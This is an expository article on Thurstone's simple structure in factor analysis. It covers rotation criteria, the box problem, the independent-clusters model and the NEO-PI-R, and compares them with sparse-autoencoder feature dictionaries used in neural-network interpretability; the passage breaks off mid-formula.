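# Thurstone's simple structure and sparse feature dictionaries for neural networks

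## Factor loadings and dictionary features in the same terms

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods for explaining the correlations among many observed variables by a few unobserved ones, called factors. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to make sense of mental test scores. Its main product is a table of loadings, with a row for each test, a column for each factor, and a weight in each cell relating that test to that factor. Factor analysts have argued since the 1930s about how simple this table should be. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted it to have many zeros. Others later adopted a stricter rule that allows each test only one nonzero loading.

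Researchers who study the internals of neural networks now face a similar choice. They train a small separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express a large network's internal activity as a combination of a few active units from a large set. They call these units features, and many hope that each feature will represent one concept. Factor analysts have long experience with the corresponding hope about tests, but that experience carries over only if the two methods share a notation.

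### The factor model

Thurstone, in *Multiple Factor Analysis* (1931), assumed that a person's score on a test is a sum of products. Each product multiplies the person's standing in one ability by the weight of that ability in the test. With three factors, the score on test a is

S_a = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃

where the x's are the person's standard scores on the factors and the a's are the loadings. If the factors are uncorrelated, the cross products average out to zero, and the correlation between tests a and b is simply

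r_ab = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃.

In one of Thurstone's examples, four factors (interest in science, language, people and business) could account for the correlations among the interests of eighteen professions. Engineering loaded high on science and rather low on language, and law had the reverse pattern. The ministry loaded high on both people and language, so even in this early example one row of the loading table had two large entries.

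Thurstone deliberately left out of these equations whatever is peculiar to a single test. Later writers put it back. Fukasaku, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations*, write the model as

x = μ + Λf + ε.

Here x holds the p observed variables and μ their means. Λ (capital lambda) is the loading table, with p rows and k columns, and f holds the k factors. The last term, ε, is the part of each variable that the factors do not explain, and the model assumes these parts are uncorrelated with one another.

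### Why fit does not fix the axes

Suppose items A and B have loadings of (.8, 0) and (0, .8) on two uncorrelated factors. Their correlation under the model is .8 × 0 + 0 × .8 = 0, and the factors explain .8² = .64 of the variance of each item. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees changes the loadings to (.57, .57) for A and (−.57, .57) for B. The correlation is now −.57 × .57 + .57 × .57, which is still 0, and the explained variance is still .64, apart from rounding. The two tables of loadings therefore fit any data on these items equally well. But someone reading the original table would conclude that the items measure different things, while someone reading the rotated table would conclude that both measure the second factor and have opposite loadings on the first.

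The predicted covariances depend on the loadings only through the product ΛΛᵀ. As Sturma writes in *Matching-Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*, ΛΛᵀ = (ΛQ)(QᵀΛᵀ) for every orthogonal matrix Q, so a rigid turn of the axes leaves the predicted covariances unchanged. Thurstone showed this geometrically by representing each test as a point on the surface of a ball, with the correlation between two tests equal to the cosine of the angle between their points. The correlations determine where the points lie relative to one another, but the location of the axes is "arbitrary and not at all given by the intercorrelations". Factor analysts call this rotational indeterminacy, and they call a change of axes that leaves the fit unchanged a rotation. If they allow the factors to correlate, any invertible change of axes leaves the fit unchanged, provided the factor correlations change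 with it.

### Simple structure and the independent-clusters model

Someone therefore has to choose the axes. Thurstone preferred axes that produce many zeros in the loading table, an ideal he named simple structure and later defined with five criteria. In *Basic Factor Models*, Gorsuch calls this choice of principle mathematically arbitrary and explains that Thurstone hoped a variable would keep the same pattern of loadings in a different analysis containing the same factors.

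An invented table for seven test items makes the definitions concrete.

| Item | Verbal | Numerical | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | .8 | 0 | 0 |
| Synonyms | .7 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 0 | .8 | 0 |
| Number series | 0 | .7 | 0 |
| Word problems | .3 (secondary) | .6 (salient) | 0 |
| Mental rotation | 0 | 0 | .8 |
| Paper folding | 0 | 0 | .7 |

This table has simple structure. Most of its entries are zero, and every row has at least one zero, but a row may have two nonzero entries, as the row for word problems does. Its .6 is a salient loading, large enough to help an analyst name the numerical factor. Its .3 is a secondary loading, a smaller weight on a factor other than the item's main one. If the .3 were zero, the table would fit the independent-clusters model, in which each variable loads on exactly one factor.

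Terminology in this area is loose. Revelle and Rocklin (1979) used "simple structure" for the strict form, in which each item loads on exactly one factor. Fukasaku and colleagues use the term "perfect simple structure" and require at most one nonzero loading in each row, which also allows a row of all zeros. The difference between "at most one" and "exactly one" matters much more for learned features than for test items, because many learned features match no concept on a researcher's list.

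With uncorrelated factors, the .3 loading of word problems on the verbal factor implies a correlation with vocabulary of .8 × .3 = .24. The strict table omits that loading and so predicts zero. An analyst can recover the .24 by letting the verbal and numerical factors correlate at .5, since .8 × .5 × .6 = .24. But the strict table then predicts a correlation of .8 × .5 × .8 = .32 between vocabulary and addition, which are uncorrelated in the original table. *Factor Structure of the Affective Style Questionnaire in Flemish Adolescents* repeats the standing objection to the strict form, that false zeros distort the factors in this way and inflate the correlations between them.

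Small loadings can matter to fit. *The influence of the trainer on the motivation and resilience of sportspeople* prints two sets of loadings from real data side by side, for fourteen scores and five factors, one with secondary loadings fixed at zero and one with them free. The twelfth score loads .76 on its own factor in the first set, and .67 on that factor and .13 on another in the second. None of the freed loadings exceeds .15 in absolute value. Freeing them nonetheless lowered the chi-square measure of misfit by 81.5 for 36 extra parameters (56 freed loadings, less the 20 conditions needed to pin down five correlated axes again), far more than chance would produce. *Constraints for non-zero secondary loadings in confirmatory factor analysis* (2015) keeps the secondary loadings but makes them cancel out over each block of items.

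Adopting the strict form also assumes something about the data, while choosing axes does not. Fukasaku and colleagues prove that a rigid rotation of the axes can reach the strict form only if the rows of the loading table fall into k or fewer groups, with all rows in a group parallel and rows in different groups at right angles. The word-problem row in the table above breaks this condition by itself, because it points partly along one axis and partly along another. If the condition holds, the strict table is the best solution under the common rotation criteria, including varimax, up to the order and signs of the columns. Thurstone's looser pattern has no such guarantee, which is an advantage of the strict form.

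But an analyst can fix the axes without limiting each row to one nonzero loading. In Sturma's socio-economic example, with five variables and two factors, population and employment load on one factor, schooling loads on the other, and services and housing load on both. Only three of the ten loadings are zero, yet for almost all values of the other seven, the covariances determine them up to the sign of a column. Not every pattern of zeros is enough. Sturma counted 174 patterns that determine the loadings among 562 with up to seven variables and three factors, all of which met a basic ordering condition.

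### The sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for the current token. Studying an activation one number, or neuron, at a time often works poorly because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit with one meaning monosemantic.

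Their remedy was to write the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + e.

Each d is a direction of unit length in activation space, each f is the strength of that feature on the token, b is a fixed offset and e is the error that remains. With the directions as columns of a matrix D, the dictionary, this becomes x = b + Df + e. An encoder computes the strengths by a linear map followed by a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Training then minimises

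‖x − b − Df‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum of strengths, called the L1 penalty, pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly it does so. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a larger λ gives sparser codes but a worse reconstruction. It also describes the TopK variant, which drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths. The average number of features active on a token is called L0.

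The two models line up almost symbol by symbol.

| Factor model | Sparse autoencoder | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| x, one person's p scores | x, the n numbers of one token's activation | Factor analysts usually fit the correlations; the autoencoder fits the activations themselves |
| μ, the means | b, the offset | Little |
| Λ, p rows by k columns | D, n rows by m columns | Thurstone wanted zeros in Λ; the training objective has no term for zeros in D |
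| f, the factor scores | f, the feature strengths | Factor scores take either sign; strengths are zero or positive, and mostly zero |
| ε, the unexplained part | e, the reconstruction error | The factor model assumes ε is uncorrelated across variables; e is whatever remains |

In both models, doubling a column of the table and halving the matching factor or strength leaves the prediction unchanged. Factor analysts prevent this rescaling by giving factors unit variance, and dictionary learners by giving the directions unit length. *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (Bach, Mairal and Ponce, 2008) discusses the unit-length convention for the whole class of such models.

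The rotation problem has a counterpart in feature dictionaries. Replacing D with DQ and f with Qᵀf leaves the reconstruction unchanged but changes the penalty. For example, if two feature directions are perpendicular, a token with only the first feature active, at strength 1, has the code (1, 0). After the 45-degree turn used above, its code is (.71, .71), and the penalty has risen from 1 to 1.41. A token with the code (0, 1) now has (−.71, .71), which a ReLU encoder cannot produce because its outputs are never negative. Zeros in the codes can therefore be used to choose among axes that fit equally well, as Thurstone used zeros in the loadings.

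### More features than dimensions

The largest difference between the methods is the number of factors or features relative to the number of variables. Classical factor analysis generally has fewer factors than variables, as when Thurstone explained eighteen professions with four factors. Dictionaries generally have more features than variables. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, concentrating on one with 4,096. The dictionaries in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also have far more features than the activation has entries.

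According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a small example in which three features have directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If only one feature is active, with strength t, reading along its direction gives t and reading along each of the others gives −t/2. A ReLU removes the negative values, so all three features are read exactly from two dimensions. If all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and no method can tell that token from one with no active features. Sparsity makes such collisions rare because few features are active at once.

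It remains a hypothesis about trained networks, and polysemantic neurons do not establish it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along two neuron axes, rotating them by 45 degrees makes both neurons polysemantic, even though the feature directions stay perpendicular and do not overlap. This is the two-item example with neurons in place of items.

### Three tables that could be simple

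"Load on one only" can be a rule about three different tables in this setting.

| Table | What a cell holds | Who wants zeros in it |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons by features | The weight of a neuron in a feature's direction | Thurstone, in the matching table of tests by factors |
| Tokens by features | The strength of a feature on a token | Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder |
| Features by concepts | How far a feature's activity goes with a concept | Anyone who hopes for one meaning per feature |

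The neurons-by-features table cannot meet the strict form when a dictionary has more features than neurons. If each of 512 neurons belongs to only one feature, at most 512 features can have any neurons, so a dictionary of 4,096 features would have at least 3,584 empty columns. If superposition is real, many features must share each neuron.

The strict form is possible for the tokens-by-features table, where it amounts to clustering, an old method. An L0 of exactly one on every token means that each token has a single active feature, so the features sort the tokens into groups. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) writes clustering as a matrix factorisation in which every code is a string of zeros with a single 1. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that an autoencoder with such codes has exactly the same objective as k-means, the standard clustering algorithm,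 which represents each point by the centre of its group. If the active feature can vary in strength, the tokens still form groups, but the match with k-means is no longer exact, because the tokens in a group lie near a ray from the offset rather than near a point.

Allowing only one active feature per token amounts to clustering, which describes language poorly. Clustering would need a separate group for tokens in French legal texts about dogs, while a code with several active features could combine features for French, law and dogs. With 4,096 features, one active at a time gives 4,096 groups, while two at a time give about 8.4 million pairs. A bigger dictionary doesn't solve the problem. Bach and colleagues prove that with an L1 penalty on the codes and no limit on the number of dictionary elements, an optimal solution copies the fitted data vectors into the dictionary and gives each a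 code with one nonzero entry, which makes the codes as sparse as possible but explains nothing about the data.

Bricken and colleagues trained language models with only one neuron active at a time and found that the neurons could still be polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next token with certainty in a quarter of cases, but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for either A or B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. This argument depends on the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, and Bricken and colleagues note that it need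 not apply under squared error, which sparse autoencoders use. Even so, training a sparse autoencoder enforces only sparse codes, not a single meaning for each unit.

### One meaning per feature

Training produces the other two tables, but researchers build the features-by-concepts table afterwards by comparing where each feature is active with where each concept applies. That table therefore depends on which concepts they thought to include. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) notes that two existing scores for whether a feature has a single meaning need externally supplied concept labels.

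Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as the set of examples it applies to and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. The relation between concepts and features is then many-to-many. In their illustration, three features cover the concept "tiger", and one of the three also covers "car". They also show that, in a ReLU autoencoder, one feature can pick out a concept exactly if and only if a flat boundary in activation space separates all the concept's examples from all other examples. If every concept passes this test, one feature per concept is enough. A concept whose examples lie in the middle of the others fails it, however large the dictionary, and concepts nested inside broader ones are a likely source of such failures.

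*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides an early count from outside language, using vectors that summarise patches of the Earth's surface. In one set of vectors, the raw dimensions matched a median of seven groups of concepts, whereas 94% of the live features (those that activate at all) matched at most one. Most of those features matched no group, so they do not meet the strict form, which requires exactly one. A baseline with a frozen dictionary scored 92%, and 995 of its features matched some group, against 609 for the trained autoencoder. A high share of features that match at most one group is therefore weak evidence that training has found single-concept features.

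Researchers reading this table face the same choice that factor analysts faced with theirs. They can insist on one concept per feature and treat everything else as a defect, or they can accept a main concept with small secondary loadings, perhaps positive and negative ones that cancel over a group of features. Four factors cannot give eighteen professions a column each, so some sharing is inevitable. A dictionary with 131,072 columns has room to give many concepts their own feature, but sharing could take far fewer features. By the counting bound of Zhang and colleagues, a thousand concepts need a thousand features if each concept must have its own, but could in principle need as few as 45 if a concept may be a single feature or a pair. That bound only counts combinations, and does not guarantee that a trained autoencoder would find them or that anyone could interpret them.

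## Thurstone's box measurements and the meaning of simple structure

Thurstone tested simple structure on data whose factors he already knew. He took a set of boxes, computed many measures from their three dimensions, and asked whether factor analysis could recover the dimensions from the correlations among the measures.

Thurstone produced two sets of box data. For the first, in 1940, he made up twenty boxes and computed twenty measures, which R Documentation's *ThurstoneBox20* lists. Nine of them, such as the logarithm of the length, depend on a single dimension. The second set, in his 1947 textbook, has thirty boxes and 26 measures. It is harder and became the standard version. *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Browne, 2001) calls these boxes hypothetical too, but *ThurstoneBox26* (2024), the documentation for a digital copy of Thurstone's loadings, quotes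 him as saying that the measurements "were actually made in the Psychometric Laboratory". He published the correlations but not the raw measurements.

With x, y and z for the three dimensions, the 26 measures are as follows.

| Measures | Number | Dimensions in each |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 3 | 1 |
| Products: xy, xz, yz | 3 | 2 |
| Products with a square: x²y, xy² and so on | 6 | 2 |
| Ratios: x/y, y/x and so on | 6 | 2 |
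| Perimeters of the faces: 2x + 2y and so on | 3 | 2 |
| Diagonals of the faces: √(x² + y²) and so on | 3 | 2 |
| Volume: xyz | 1 | 3 |
| Diagonal of the box: √(x² + y² + z²) | 1 | 3 |

If each measure loads on the dimensions in its formula, 23 of the 26 rows in Thurstone's own demonstration of simple structure have more than one nonzero loading. These rows break the independent-clusters model, which allows only one nonzero loading per row. The table has 27 zeros, while that model would require 52.

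### Recovering the dimensions

Logarithms turn products into sums, so the expected loadings are easy to calculate. Suppose log x, log y and log z are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Then log(xy) = log x + log y has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with both log x and log y, so its correlation with each is 1/√2 ≈ .71. When factors are uncorrelated, these correlations are the loadings, so log(xy) loads .71 on two factors. Similarly, log(xyz) has a variance of 3 and loads 1/√3 ≈ .58 on all three.

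Thurstone did not take logarithms, because he also wanted to show that factor analysis works as an approximation when measures are not simple sums of the factors. The approximation is good. The table below compares the loadings expected from the logarithms with loadings Browne obtained from Thurstone's data, keeping the factors uncorrelated.

| Measure | Expected on x, y, z | Obtained on x, y, z |
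|---|---|---|
| x | 1, 0, 0 | .98, .04, .12 |
| xy | .71, .71, 0 | .71, .66, .18 |
| x²y | .89, .45, 0 | .88, .42, .18 |
| x/y | .71, −.71, 0 | .63, −.77, −.03 |
| xyz | .58, .58, .58 | .58, .54, .60 |

Thurstone extracted three factors by an early hand method, then rotated the axes on graphs until the zero loadings appeared, allowing the factors to correlate. Browne closely reproduced his result by computer. In that solution, the variable xy loads .64 on both the x and y factors and −.01 on the z factor. The correlations between factors range from .21 to .28, as expected if boxes that are large in one dimension tend to be large in the others.

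Other researchers copied the idea. In *Evaluation of Factor Analytic Research Procedures by Means of Simulated Correlation Matrices*, Tucker, Koopman and Linn (1969) mention two studies that Raymond Cattell and his co-workers published in 1962, one on balls and one on cups of coffee. Cattell's group knew the right answer in advance from the physics of the objects, an advantage that analysts of mental tests never have. But each such study is a single demonstration, so Tucker and colleagues simulated 54 correlation matrices. In their three-factor simulations, they intended each variable to depend either on one factor or equally on two, and their random procedure assigns two factors to about four in nine variables. They nevertheless called the result "a fairly strong simple structure", so some specialists were still using the term in Thurstone's sense in 1969.

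### The five criteria

In 1947 Thurstone gave five rules for a table with m factors:

1. Every row has at least one zero.
2. Every column has at least m zeros.
3. For every pair of columns, several rows have a zero in one column but not in the other.
4. If there are four or more factors, several rows have zeros in both columns of every pair.
5. For every pair of columns, only a few rows have nonzero loadings in both.

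The box measures do not quite satisfy Thurstone's rules. Volume and the diagonal of the box depend on all three dimensions, so their rows have no zeros and break rule 1. Each column has nine zeros, which satisfies rule 2's requirement of three. But any two columns both have nonzero loadings in nine rows, and it is unclear whether nine out of 26 counts as "a few".

Browne reports the psychologist Allen Yates's view that Thurstone meant only rule 1 to define simple structure and added the other rules to make the position of the axes unique and stable. With correlated factors, m − 1 zeros in each column are generally enough to fix the axes, and rule 2 requires one more as a safeguard.

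Thurstone used the thirty boxes to illustrate his hope that a test's loadings would stay the same when the other tests in the battery changed. A measure computed only from length and width should have a zero loading on height, regardless of which other measures are in the analysis. Unrotated factors lack this property because the first one runs through the middle of whichever variables the analyst included.

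Statisticians were not convinced, because the correlations are the same before and after rotation and so cannot confirm that the rotated axes are real. No one had shown that simple structure gives the promised stability either. In *Factor Analysis*, a book-length attack on simple structure, Ertel (2013) quotes John Butler's 1969 complaint that it does not solve the problem of invariance, and Bernd Fittkau's 1968 finding that rotated factors changed when variables were added or replaced. The rules are also worded imprecisely, and Fukasaku and colleagues had to replace "several" with numerical minimums before they could prove anything about the rules. Decades after most of the dispute, Rohe and Zeng (2022) proved that varimax rotation can recover true axes under certain conditions on the factors.

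### Formulas for simplicity

Rotation by hand took weeks or even months, and analysts could use what they knew about the variables each time they turned the axes. A computer needs a formula, and Thurstone had proposed one in 1935. For three factors, it multiplies the squared loadings in each row, a²b²c², and adds up the products over all rows. The total is zero when every row contains a zero, as rule 1 requires. But his procedure for minimising it failed. The formula also has a weakness, since a single zero in a row makes the product zero whatever the other loadings are.

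John Carroll's criterion of 1953 uses pairs of loadings instead:

a²b² + a²c² + b²c².

The analyst again sums this over all rows and looks for the lowest total. The total is zero only if no row has more than one nonzero loading, so the ideal is essentially the strict form.

Quartimax, which several people proposed independently at about the same time, maximises the sum of

a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴.

It looks different but gives the same answer when the factors are uncorrelated. A rigid turn of the axes leaves a² + b² + c² unchanged in every row, and

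(a² + b² + c²)² = (a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴) + 2(a²b² + a²c² + b²c²).

The left side is constant, so raising the quartimax score must lower Carroll's.

Both criteria also reach their ideal when every variable loads on the same factor and all other columns are empty. Henry Kaiser's varimax, published in 1958, was less prone to produce such a general factor. If A, B and C are the sums of squared loadings in the three columns and p is the number of variables, varimax maximises

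(quartimax score) − (A² + B² + C²)/p.

This equals p times the sum, over columns, of the variance of the squared loadings. If every variable loads .8 on the same factor and zero on the rest, the squared loadings don't vary within any column, so the score is zero, the worst possible.

Yates returned to Thurstone's product in 1987 with a criterion called geomin, which takes the mth root of each row's product before adding. Browne added a small number ε, usually .01, to each squared loading so that one zero no longer hides everything else in the row. For three factors, geomin minimises the sum of

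∛[(a² + ε)(b² + ε)(c² + ε)].

Three rows, each with squared loadings that sum to 1, show how much the criteria differ.

| Row | Carroll (low is simple) | Quartimax (high is simple) | Geomin, ε = 0 (low is simple) | Geomin, ε = .01 (low is simple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | .05 |
| (.71, .71, 0) | .25 | .50 | 0 | .14 |
| (.58, .58, .58) | .33 | .33 | .33 | .34 |

Carroll's criterion penalizes a variable with two equal loadings three quarters as much as one spread evenly over all three factors. Geomin without ε gives the variable with two loadings no penalty. With ε = .01, its penalty is slightly higher than that of a variable with a single loading, but still much closer to that than to the penalty for an even spread.

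### Why the standard methods fail on the boxes

Quartimax and varimax both pick the wrong axes for the nine of Thurstone's measures that describe a flat rectangle with sides x and y: the two sides, their product, the two products with a square, the two ratios, the perimeter and the diagonal. The loadings are the logarithmic ones from above, with the perimeter and diagonal treated as loading equally on both sides. With the axes at x and y, the quartimax score is 5.86. Turning the axes by 45 degrees raises it to 7.64, the highest score any turn can reach, and varimax also scores highest there. One axis now represents size, with the product, perimeter and diagonal on it, and the other represents shape, with the ratios on it. These five measures now load on a single axis, but x and y no longer do. Both criteria pick these axes, which have the most single-loading variables. Turning the x and y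 axes the same way also raises the quartimax score for all 26 measures, but only from 15.2 to 15.5.

Browne ran each of the main criteria on Thurstone's correlations from 100 random starting positions, because a rotation program can stop at a solution that is better than similar solutions but not the best overall.

| Criterion | Factors may correlate | Solutions found | Starts that recovered the dimensions | Best-scoring solution correct |
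|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartimax | No | 1 | 0% | No |
| Varimax | No | 1 | 0% | No |
| Direct quartimin | Yes | 1 | 0% | No |
| Minimum entropy | No | 2 | 56% | No |
| Geomin | No | 4 | 27% | No |
| Geomin | Yes | 4 | 16% | Yes |

Direct quartimin applies Carroll's criterion to the loadings of correlated factors. Jennrich and Sampson (1966) introduced the method in *Rotation for Simple Loadings* and tried it on the box problem. Minimum entropy favors columns with a few large loadings and many small ones.

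Quartimax, varimax and direct quartimin give the same wrong answer every time. Geomin with correlated factors was the only method in the table whose best-scoring solution was the right one, but 84 of its 100 starts missed it. With the other methods, only someone who already knew about the boxes could have picked out the correct solution. Fukasaku and colleagues also found, in simulated loading tables, that the best-scoring solution was not always the simplest. They computed every solution at which a criterion levels off, and some were simpler than the one with the best score, particularly under varimax.

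Edward Cureton and Stanley Mulaik found a partial remedy in 1975. Before rotating, they estimated which variables depend on only one factor and gave those variables more weight. With these weights, every criterion in the table recovered the dimensions, because x, y and z determined the axes. But the estimate can be badly wrong, as in a table Browne made up of ten variables that each load on one of three uncorrelated factors, and two weak variables with two loadings of .1. The method gave the first ten variables a weight of zero and the two weak ones a weight of .92. After varimax rotation, variables that had loaded .9 on one factor loaded .52 on all three.

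The choice of criterion doesn't matter much when most variables have one main loading. On a well-known set of 24 psychological tests, about two thirds of which were nearly pure measures of one factor, Browne got similar and sensible results from nearly every criterion. Simplicity is also not the only possible guide, even for the boxes. Jennrich and Trendafilov (2005), in *Independent component analysis as a rotation method*, looked for statistically independent factors instead and reached what they call "a very different solution".

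### How one loading per item became the norm

Thurstone's rule 1 lets a variable load on all factors but one. Researchers later narrowed this to a single loading, in good part because of the software they used. Varimax was quick, required no training in hand rotation, and worked well on pure variables, which load on only one factor. Browne recalls that journal reviewers were slow to accept anything else, and that few people looked for the more complex patterns Thurstone had thought realistic. Yates suspected that researchers had even begun choosing pure variables because the available methods worked only on those. If so, varimax's success on published data is weak evidence that the single-loading pattern describes minds, because researchers had selected the data to fit that pattern.

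Test construction supplied a better reason for the strict form, in which each item depends on only one factor. A psychologist may want to measure sociability by adding up the answers to one group of items and impulsivity by adding up the answers to another, and an item that belongs to both groups makes the scales overlap. Revelle and Rocklin (1979), in *Very Simple Structure*, defend the strict form on this ground. They accept that no whole test depends on only one factor, but think it helpful to assume that a single item does, and justifiable if the item is well written. They acknowledge in a footnote that their definition of simple structure does not perfectly agree with Thurstone's.

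They designed their method to choose the number of factors. The analyst rotates a solution, keeps only the largest loading in each row, sets the rest to zero, and checks how well this reduced table reproduces the correlations. The index is

1 − (mean squared residual correlation)/(mean squared original correlation),

and the analyst picks the number of factors that makes it highest. In the earlier invented table, the method would drop the secondary loading of word problems and count the correlation it explained as error.

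In 32 simulated data sets, the index found the right number of factors 30 times. A common maximum likelihood test was right 25 times, and the popular rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 was right only once. But Revelle and Rocklin had given each simulated item one loading of .55 and zeros everywhere else. The simulations therefore show that the method can count factors when each item loads on only one, but not how well it works on real items, whose smaller loadings, they note, "are rarely exactly zero". The method can also allow two or more loadings per item, but the index always rises when more are allowed, so it cannot be used to decide how many an item needs.

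Karl Jöreskog's confirmatory factor analysis, published in 1969, made the zero loadings a hypothesis. The analyst specifies in advance which loadings are zero, and the program fixes them at zero while estimating the rest. The method allows a variable to load on several factors, so a researcher could fit Thurstone's boxes with 51 free loadings. In practice, many researchers freed only one loading per item.

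Confirmatory models improved on rotation in one respect, because the data can show that they are wrong. But a loading wrongly fixed at zero is hard to find. Browne points out that it shows up only indirectly, through poor overall fit and indices that suggest which loading to free. He recommends instead rotating towards a partly specified target, which brings the chosen loadings as close to zero as the data allow, so a badly chosen one remains visibly large. Strict confirmatory models of personality questionnaires often fail to fit, and researchers who then free one loading after another are doing exploratory analysis again, even if they call it confirmatory.

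### What happens to a general factor

Charles Spearman, whose work Thurstone was generalising, explained the correlations among mental tests by one general factor, g, common to all of them. Thurstone had objected in 1931 that Spearman's method works badly for factors shared by some tests but not others. Spearman's side objected, with equal justification, that rotation to simple structure will remove g even if it exists, because rule 2 requires at least m zeros in each factor's column and a general factor has none.

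Suppose two verbal tests load .7 on a general factor and .4 on a second factor, while two numerical tests load .7 and −.4. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives the verbal tests loadings of .78 and .21, and the numerical tests .21 and .78. The general factor seems to have disappeared, but the intelligence researcher Arthur Jensen, whom Ertel quotes, explained that its variance is only scattered among the small loadings, here the .21s.

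Ertel gives a medical example from Karl Überla, who measured the systolic and diastolic blood pressure of 90 men six times in half an hour. Before rotation, the twelve readings had a large common factor and a smaller one that separated systolic from diastolic readings. Varimax replaced these with a systolic factor and a diastolic factor, which Überla thought was the only sensible solution. Ertel argues that this solution hides the obvious fact that both readings measure the pressure in one circulatory system.

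Thurstone responded by letting the factors correlate and then analysing the correlations between them. In the four-test example, each test can load .81 on its own factor and zero on the other, provided the two factors correlate at .51. A second-order factor can account for the .51, because it explains correlations between factors the way ordinary factors explain correlations between tests. In *Second-order factors* (1944), Thurstone suggested that such factors might reconcile the rival theories of intelligence. A British critic joked in 1958 that the general factor had returned after being thrown out.

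This reply succeeds, but a loading table in the strict form, with one loading per test, cannot include g. The model can represent g only if the factors may correlate, and then only outside the table. Alternatively, each test can have two loadings, one on a general factor and one on a narrower group factor. In the example, both loadings would be .57, and the model would again reproduce the correlations exactly. Ertel cites 1992 work by Robert Gibbons and Donald Hedeker in which a model of this kind fitted knowledge tests and depression questionnaires better than simple structure did.

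### Variables with several causes

Ertel's main objection is that almost everything scientists observe has several causes, and a method that tries to assign each variable to one factor hides them. Seeing a colour, for example, depends on three types of receptor in the eye. His alternative, Varimin, reverses varimax by rotating the factors so that variables load on as many of them as possible.

He interprets the resulting factors with a method borrowed from linguistics. The analyst looks for two variables with nearly equal loadings on every factor but one, and interprets that factor from the difference between them. A chair and a stool, for instance, differ in whether they have a backrest. This answers the old worry that a factor on which everything loads can't be interpreted, but the method needs well-matched pairs, which a small set of variables may not contain.

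The criticism does not apply to Thurstone. The book's foreword defines simple structure strictly, as a high loading on one factor and loadings near zero on all the others, but Thurstone's rules allow variables with several causes, and most of his box measures have them. The criticism is fair for varimax and one-loading scales, and the rectangle example supports it. In that example, the true axes have the lowest varimax score of any position, so a rotation that minimised the score, rather than maximising it as varimax does, would find x and y exactly.

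But it would do so only because seven of the nine measures depend on both sides. With the two unrelated items from the opening example, a rotation that favors spread would turn the axes 45 degrees and mix the items. The correlations do not fix the axes, so they cannot guarantee the foreword's claim that Varimin will find a simple solution if the data contain no complexity. Varimax assumes that most variables are pure and Varimin that most are mixed, and each goes wrong when its assumption is false. Rule 1 assumes less than either, because it requires only that each variable be unaffected by at least one factor.

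## A personality questionnaire that rejects zero secondary loadings

The revised NEO Personality Inventory (NEO-PI-R) is a well-known example of a questionnaire that strict confirmatory models fail to fit. Its 240 questions are grouped into 30 facet scales, such as anxiety and assertiveness, with six facets for each of five broad traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. *The NEO Personality Inventory–Revised* (Furnham, Guenole and colleagues, 2012) reports that the independent-clusters model, which assigns each facet to only one trait, has fitted so poorly that in 1996 one of the questionnaire's developers suggested giving up confirmatory factor analysis.

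André Beauducel, a psychologist at the University of Bonn, proposed a milder remedy in *Constraints for non-zero secondary loadings in confirmatory factor analysis*. He kept the secondary loadings but required the positive and negative ones to cancel out. He then compared three models on the facet scores of 587 Germans recruited through newspaper advertisements.

| Model | Secondary loadings | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR |
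|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | All 120 fixed at zero | 3,430 | 395 | .114 | .627 | .143 |
| Balanced | All 120 free, under 20 balance conditions | 925 | 295 | .060 | .923 | .030 |
| Specification search | The 49 that most improved the fit | 1,025 | 346 | .058 | .917 | .037 |

A model's degrees of freedom are the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of parameters it estimates. Thirty facets have 465 variances and covariances. The strict model estimates 70 parameters (30 loadings, 30 residual variances and 10 factor correlations), which leaves 395 degrees of freedom for testing its fit.

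Chi-square measures the gap between the observed covariances and those the model predicts, scaled up by the sample size, so the same misfit gives a larger value in a larger sample. For a correct model it should be close to the degrees of freedom, and here it is almost nine times as large. When Furnham and colleagues fitted the same strict model to 3,715 British men, they got 17,641 on the same 395 degrees of freedom, although the model was about equally wrong in both countries. The other three indices correct for sample size.

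RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, is the misfit per degree of freedom:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (n − 1))].

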